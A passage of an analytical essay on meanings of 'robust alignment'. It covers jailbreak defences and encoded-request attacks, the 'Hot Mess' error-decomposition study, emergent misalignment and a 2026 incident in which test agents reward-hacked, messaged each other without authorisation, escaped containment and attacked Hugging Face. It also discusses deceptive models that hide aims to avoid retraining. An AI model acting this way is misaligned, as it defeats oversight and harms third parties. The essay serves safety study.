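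Another 2023 paper, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment*, misreports the first experiment. It credits Carlini's group with demonstrating that aligned models effectively counter a wide range of attacks, including adversarial inputs. The group found this only for existing text attacks, and their abstract warns that the failure of those attacks does not prove that the models stay aligned. The survey omits both the warning and the pictures. It does go on to describe jailbreaks that work, so its readers would not have concluded that the problem was solved.

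### A filter called "Robustly Aligned LLM"

Cao and colleagues built a defence around an existing model without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. The model starts to answer the request. If the answer opens with a typical refusal, the system rejects the request.
2. Otherwise the system makes 20 copies of the request, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and gives the copies to the same model.
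3. If the model refuses more than 20% of the copies, the system rejects the request. If not, the user gets the original answer.

The method assumes that the text an attacker adds will stop working if some words are deleted. A harmful question usually remains recognisable after losing some words. The threshold has to be above zero because deletion can also spoil harmless questions. "Do you like apples?" may become "Do you apples?", and the model may then reply that it can't answer.

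| Model and attack | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Harmless questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, automatic attack | 98.7%, 10.7% | 99.3%, 98.7% |
| Guanaco, automatic attack | 96.0%, 6.7% | 95.3%, 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, handwritten prompts | 82.0%, 8.0% | 99.3%, 99.3% |

The paper also contains a guarantee, but it covers very little. Let c be the probability that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives the deletion. Suppose the same harmful request is padded with meaningless filler instead of the attacker's text. If the model refuses randomly shortened versions of this padded request with a probability above 0.2 + c, the system will reject the attack, provided it makes enough copies. No probability exceeds 1, so c has to be below 0.8. When the system deletes 30% of the tokens, c is 0.7 for one added token and about 0.91 for two, so at these settings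 the theorem protects only against an attacker who adds one token.

The case for the defence therefore depends on the experiments. Cao's group tried several attacks designed for this defence, and none did better than the original attack. They suspected that two of these attacks failed because the system returns the same fixed sentence whenever it rejects a request, which gives the search no indication of which changes help. Some of the image defences that were later broken had blocked the usual search in a similar way.

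### Comparing the two senses

Hubinger and colleagues defined "robustly aligned" in 2019 as a property of a learned objective that agrees with the base objective across distributions. Neither of the 2023 papers cites their work. Carlini's group also used the phrase "robustly aligned models", for the models they hoped attack research would help build. The two meanings probably arose independently, since "robust" and "aligned" were both common words by then. They differ greatly when described using Freiesleben and Grote's four slots.

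| | Hubinger and colleagues, robust alignment | Carlini and colleagues, adversarial alignment | Cao and colleagues, robustly aligned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Agreement between the learned objective and the base objective | Output without toxic words | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Modifier | The data the model meets | The user's text or image | Text added to a harmful request |
| Domain | Possible future data, in testing, deployment or further training | Up to 30 tokens in the main text test; any image | Added text of any kind in principle; known attacks in the experiments |
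| Tolerance | None stated | None in principle, since one success counts as harm | None stated; about 10% of attacks still succeed |

Neither sense implies the other. A model could resist every jailbreak and still be pseudo-aligned in the 2019 sense. For example, its only aim might be to stay in service for as long as possible, and it might refuse every harmful request because it has worked out that its developers would retrain it if it ever helped with a crime. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of pseudo-alignment deceptive alignment, in which the model pursues the base objective only as a means to an aim of its own. The model would stop refusing whenever refusal no longer served that aim.

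A model could pursue exactly what its training rewarded, in every situation, but accept people's claims too readily. Someone who convincingly poses as a pharmacist could then get it to explain how to prepare a dangerous dose. The model fails the jailbreak test, although its objective is unchanged and is the intended one. In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure, because the model could not detect the lie, though the harm could be serious.

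The third case is Cao's filter, which cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 98.7% to 10.7% without changing the model's parameters. Whatever objective Vicuna had learned therefore stayed the same. The filter helps anyone who offers the model to the public, but it only checks requests for signs that the model would refuse them, so it does not protect against a harmful action that the model takes during an innocent task.

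The 2019 definition doesn't mention harm, so a model that developers reward for following every instruction can be robustly aligned and still help with any crime.

Language models raise a difficulty for the 2019 definition. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if advanced models could threaten humanity, an attack that made one "become misaligned even once" would be devastating. Under the 2019 definition, the objective belongs to the trained network, so a prompt should not be able to change it. But a language model takes its task from the prompt, and an attacker's text may determine what it pursues for the rest of the conversation. Whether the attack has changed the model's objective, or the model still has a fixed objective of following instructions, depends on how one describes the model.

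### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes safety conflict with one of the other objectives. In Hubinger's terms, this looks like an outer alignment problem, because training rewards the conflicting behaviours.

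The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied collection of text, but learns to refuse from a much narrower one. It can therefore understand some inputs that its safety training didn't cover. One test of this explanation used harmful requests written in an unusual text encoding.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to encoded requests | Unclear responses to encoded requests |
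|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 0% |

The weaker model was safer here only because it couldn't read the request. Wei's group therefore rejected the idea that larger models would solve the problem without changes to safety training. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter, for example, can't block a message it can't decode.

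The idea closely matches the older distinction between capability and objective. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The encoded requests also seem to meet Shah's three conditions for goal misgeneralization. GPT-4 could probably learn to refuse them with a little extra training, its behaviour conflicts with the goal of being helpful but harmless, and that behaviour fits the goal of following instructions.

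Wei's group did not make this connection. Their 58 references include three posts from LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, but not the 2019 paper or the work on goal misgeneralization. The missing citations do not show that they misunderstood the earlier work or were unaware of it. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three authors, had co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which describes much the same failure under the name "competent errors".

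The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect. In CoinRun, a single reward fitted two goals equally well, and the coin later moved to random places. A chatbot gets its abilities and its refusals from different stages of training, and an attacker chooses inputs on which the abilities still work but the refusals fail. This makes the chatbot's failure harder to fix by adding variety to the training data. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Yet for each of 32 harmful prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks in the study succeeded. Similarly, training the defended Go programs against a known attack had left them open to new ones.

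The failure could also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-4 may be able to follow an encoded instruction without recognising it as harmful, since following an instruction and judging it may draw on different things the model has learned. Wei's group could not examine the training data or parameters of GPT-4 or Claude, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as insufficiently understood.

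*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model withstands one at a time, on the reasoning that a combination lies further from the safety training than any of its parts. A successful combination would fit this explanation but would not be strong evidence for it, because combining attacks can also add to the pressure from competing objectives. Two of the three most effective attacks on GPT-4 in 2023 deliberately used both mechanisms.

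### Are unclear objectives holding the field back?

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness in a way that overlaps with alignment. Its definition includes "adherence to intended behaviour", which covers accuracy, safety and fairness. A successful jailbreak is therefore a robustness failure by this definition and an alignment failure by Carlini's. Kumar and Mishra also complain that the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare.

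Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that this confusion slows research. They define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep its intended training objective when someone alters its input. This definition is close to that of objective robustness, but the evaluations they discuss assess a model's outputs without trying to identify what it pursues.

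Their argument starts from the history of image defences, most of which failed under later tests. Image researchers at least agreed on what a wrong answer was and limited how much an attacker could change the picture. With language models, people disagree about what is harmful, there is usually no limit on the attacker's text, and the judge of whether an attack worked is often another language model, which may be only slightly more accurate than guessing. Some benchmarks also count copying a copyrighted text as a robustness failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it, so the score mixes the stability of a model's behaviour with its developers' choices about what it should do.

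Robustness tests for language models also lack a check that is available for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence survives this attack, the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text. People still find jailbreaks that these attacks miss, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak.

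Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate alignment from robustness and to work on smaller problems with clear answers. One proposal is to test only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are easy to detect. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase, then see whether an attack can extract the key. Researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, as in the tests that Carlini's group built by brute force. Schwinn's group also prefers open models, because when a company's model resists an attack that used to work, outsiders can't tell whether the company improved the model or added a filter.

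They discuss several objections to their own position. Real attackers face a whole system of filters and monitors, so a method that protects a model in isolation may give false confidence. People discovered that simple rewordings got past most leading models, a weakness that narrow automatic tests had not revealed.

Mismatched generalisation, the claim that safety training covers fewer situations than a model's abilities do, gives a further reason for doubt. A test of one secret key or one list of slurs can't measure that coverage. A model might guard the key perfectly and still help with a crime that nobody thought to include in training. Simple tests seem well suited to measuring how strong an attack method is, but much less suited to measuring how safe a model is. Schwinn's group partly accepts this, since they offer their approach as a complement to broader evaluations.

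### Attacks, noise and resemblance to people

Wang and colleagues use "robust LLM alignment" for resistance to harmful prompts, and they train for it with a version of Mądry's min-max formula:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[r(x',y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

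Here x is a prompt, A(x) is the set of its adversarial versions, and r scores how well an answer y fits human preferences. The last term keeps the trained model π_θ close to a reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly. In practice, a second language model writes the adversarial prompts, and the two models train in turns. The small open model's rate of harmful outputs fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, and its score on a general usefulness test dropped slightly, from 6.78 to 6.59.

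The same words can also describe a training method that copes with mistakes in the preference data. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of the recorded choices are flipped by accident. If p is the true share and η the share of flipped choices, the data will show

$$q = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$$

A method that ignores the noise learns a preference of 74%. One that accounts for it can solve the equation for p and recover the 90%, provided η is known and the errors are random. This correction does not help if reviewers consistently prefer confident answers, including wrong ones. Robustness in this sense concerns errors in the training labels rather than the prompts, so a model can learn very well from noisy comparisons and still be easy to jailbreak.

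In vision research, "alignment" often means resemblance to people or animals. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether more human-like vision models are harder to attack. They used 118 models and 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal signals with recordings from primate brains, and others compare its answers with human judgements. They then attacked the models by changing pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

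Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in adversarial accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest limit and had no statistically significant relation at the other two. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks. A group of "engineering" benchmarks was the best average predictor, explaining up to 27%. Some of these measure how well a model handles distorted or unfamiliar images, so part of that relationship is between two kinds of robustness. A few individual benchmarks predicted adversarial accuracy much better than the averages did, especially those that measure whether a model relies on texture or on shape.

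Hoak and colleagues also cite earlier work that found human-like models cope better with distribution shifts. In this literature, the claim that "more aligned models are more robust" does not concern a system's goals or refusals, though readers could easily mistake it for a finding about safety.

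## 2025 to 2026: telling incompetence from a wrong objective in language models

One failed attempt rarely shows whether a system was bad at the intended task or good at a different one. Researchers can gather more evidence by giving a language model the same task many times and checking whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, to investigate whether models fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, which is the classic worry in alignment, or by acting inconsistently, which would look more like an industrial accident.

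### Splitting the error

Their method is an old one from statistics, which divides a model's error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is its average answer over many attempts. Each is a list with one number per option, so a plain "B" out of four options is (0, 1, 0, 0). Squared bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much single answers scatter around the average. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and varied the worked examples in its prompt and the random choices in its output. Their main results use a version of the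 formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same patterns with both versions.

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when a model repeats the same wrong answers every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all its error comes from variation between its answers to the same question. In this invented example, four models answer a question whose correct answer is A.

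| Model | Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | B 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Model 1's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The squared distance from the average is 0.72 for a single "A" and 0.32 for a single "B", so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.

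Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate, but the split shows that model 1 tends to make one particular mistake while model 2 guesses. Model 4 makes only the same mistake as model 1, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9 because it makes that mistake rarely. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability e and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 − e. A high value therefore shows that errors depart from the model's usual behaviour, but the errors may all be the same.

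### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions such as whether the model minds being disconnected, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. For most questions, they collected at least 30 attempts. For SWE-bench, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing them all.

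The clearest result was that, in every setting, variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions where it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

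*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the extra scatter. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long chain can make more of them look plausible. The extra scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models, and the comparison within questions does not rule this out.

Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier finding that longer reasoning protected its models against attacks, because both studies deliberately gave models more time. Answers were more scattered when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on its own. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, without changing the bias. But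 averaging can't undo a mistake an agent has already made, such as deleting a file.

The effect of model size was mixed. For Qwen3 on general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise, on the hardest. Part of the rise could come from the arithmetic in the invented example. If a larger model goes from nearly always wrong to wrong half the time, its error-incoherence rises even if it keeps making the same mistake. Accuracy did improve fastest on the hardest questions, which fits this explanation, but the arithmetic does not explain the fall on the easy ones.

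In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong, RobertM argued that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most experiments, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that two of the three settings showed a clear rise. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and organisations by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey measured people's impressions and gives little evidence about the errors of language models. Sohl-Dickstein concluded only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, and the results support this.

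### A network that imitates an optimizer

The third setting, an artificial task, comes closest to separating capability from objective. A program starts at a random point on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions and moves towards the bottom in steps of fixed length. Hägele and colleagues generated 20,000 such paths, wrote them out as digits, and trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to predict each next step. They then gave each network 4,096 new starting points and let it take 2,048 steps using its own predictions. They likened this to deliberately training a mesa-optimizer, and asked whether the network would learn the right target before it learned to pursue it reliably.

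Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that a network learns the correct objective faster than it learns to carry out a long series of steps. But the networks always chose their most probable next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points. In the experiments with questions, it came from repeated attempts at one task, so variance does not mean quite the same thing in the two cases.

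RobertM also objected to the interpretation of bias. The smaller networks stopped making progress once they could no longer follow the right path. Their bias was large only because they lacked ability, and nobody would call them misaligned. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond this experiment.

### Where the two distinctions come apart

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a model can also make consistent errors without pursuing a wrong objective. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time, so its error is all bias. Bias is therefore not equivalent to a failure of objective robustness, nor variance to a failure of capability robustness.

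Sohl-Dickstein found RobertM's contrast between ability and propensity confusing, since a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. He asked whether RobertM meant intention. The same problem came up in the collapse argument about game-playing agents, because outputs alone do not show why a model goes wrong.

The match also fails in the other direction, because a wrong aim can produce variance. If a model pursues a harmful aim in one attempt out of 100, and does the same thing each time it pursues that aim, its error-incoherence is 0.99. RobertM asked whether a model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would then differ between copies of the model and over time. Model 4 in the invented example is a counterexample, because its errors are all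 the same, although they are rare, which is certainly better than frequent.

They also disagreed about deceptive models, which hide an aim of their own. RobertM thought the paper assumed these away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias. That is true once the model acts on its aim, but while it behaves well under testing, it makes no errors for the method to divide into bias and variance.

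The paper divides bias further, into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. These resemble failures of inner and outer alignment, except that the first part also includes errors such as the wrong date. Hägele and colleagues believed that the objectives in their tasks had no serious faults, so their experiments did not test the second part. They worry that it will dominate when developers specify objectives badly, because the other errors shrink as models improve. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

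The two studies also change different things between attempts. Koch and colleagues moved the coin, so the intended goal and the proxy led to different places. Hägele and colleagues changed only the worked examples and the random choices, which tests how repeatable a model's behaviour is under nearly constant conditions. A model that has learned a proxy will look perfect on this test if the proxy and the goal still coincide.

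After the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, and the team revised it. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has "incoherence" where the revised text has "error-incoherence". A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that even real incoherence might offer little protection, since a more intelligent agent could overpower a more coherent one.

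### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments on emergent misalignment change the model itself. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version that uses the open model Llama-3.3-70B and risky financial data. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, adding a fixed vector to its internal signals as it writes. They took the vector from the original model, where it corresponded to honesty, and applied it in two ways.

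| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and steering (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of misaligned answers (%) | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 and 20.8 |
| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty benchmark (%) | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 and 74.6 |

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is good behaviour on all subjects and the modifier is the extra training. This is closer to objective robustness than to accuracy on shifted data, and Hubinger and colleagues included further training among the future data on which a robustly aligned model must keep the right objective. The match isn't exact, because the fine-tuning rewarded bad advice on purpose. The model learned to give the kind of financial advice it was shown, and the failure is that it also behaved badly on other subjects. "Give risky financial advice" and "give bad advice" both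 fit the training examples, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fitted the reward in CoinRun.

An accuracy benchmark would probably have missed the change, because a model can keep answering chemistry questions correctly while giving people dangerous advice. Even on the honesty benchmark, which is much more closely related to the problem, the score fell by only ten points. To find the change, someone has to ask the model open-ended questions on subjects outside the fine-tuning and judge the answers.

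It is less clear that the model has acquired a new objective, since it still gave acceptable answers more often than not. If every question drew a misaligned answer with the same probability of 40.7%, the rule from the invented example would give an error-incoherence of 0.59. If the model always answered some questions badly and the others well, the value would be zero. The average rate of misaligned answers is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is inconsistent on every question or reliably bad on certain subjects.

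Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is uneven across questions. The internal signals that a question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers to that question would be afterwards. The unevenness thus seems to depend partly on how the original model represents each question. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal signals in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, with moderate to high overlap. If fine-tuning changes something that the model uses for both, that would explain why the misalignment spreads beyond the training prompts.

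In a further experiment, they varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad damage. They found no strong run that both fit the training data equally well and was better aligned in general. This is some evidence that the damage was more than an accident of one training run, but a few schedules cover only a small part of what training could produce.

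The steering results suggest that the fine-tuned model still had the ability to be honest, since the old vector raised its honesty above the original level. By Shah and colleagues' reasoning, an ability that a small adjustment restores was probably there already. But misaligned answers fell by only about half, so dishonesty was only part of the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Two accounts appeared in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second account with one from Redwood Research.

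The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

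The two reports leave little doubt that the agents were competent at breaking into computer systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and divided up the work, and METR judged that even long-running single agents of similar ability would probably not have got as far. But many of the agents had already worked out the flag by forbidden means, and they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. A better-informed agent with the same aim would probably have cheated quietly and stopped. If so, lower competence led to more harm.

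METR concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gave more weight to the search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass without earning it. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness, and before joining the attack, many agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, so a misunderstanding of the rules is unlikely to explain their behavior. Some agents refused to take part.

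This looks like goal misgeneralization if the intended goal was to solve the task by permitted means or stop. The agents skilfully did something else, and there is evidence that similar models can stay within the rules. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

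The training history complicates this. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. To that extent, the model had learned what the reward favoured, so the fault lay in the reward, making this a failure of outer alignment. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages instead generalised from other training in which agents are supposed to cooperate, which is closer to misgeneralization.

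The agents also did not all pursue the same thing. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group, which is odd for an agent pursuing only its own reward. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", treating this as permission. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

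Splitting the error into bias and variance would settle little here, because a rough calculation shows that the result depends on which attempts one pools. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and fewer than 7% of them attacked Hugging Face. For the whole group, the rule 1 − e gives an error-incoherence above 0.93, which makes the incident almost pure variance. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, which gives a value below 0.1, or almost pure bias. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another.

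Faulty containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its public products and without its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

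The hundredfold drop is much stronger evidence about the whole system in which a model runs than about the model's aims. A commentator similarly worried in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that OpenAI conflates treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has four parts: alignment, containment, monitoring and incident response. The alignment part includes training that rewards an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which addresses the model's aims more directly.

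METR's evidence has gaps as well. Its investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents it studied would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. In CoinRun, researchers could change the levels and watch what the agent did. The equivalent here would be to tell new copies of the model that no scorer would read their records, and see whether they still looked for a way into Hugging Face.
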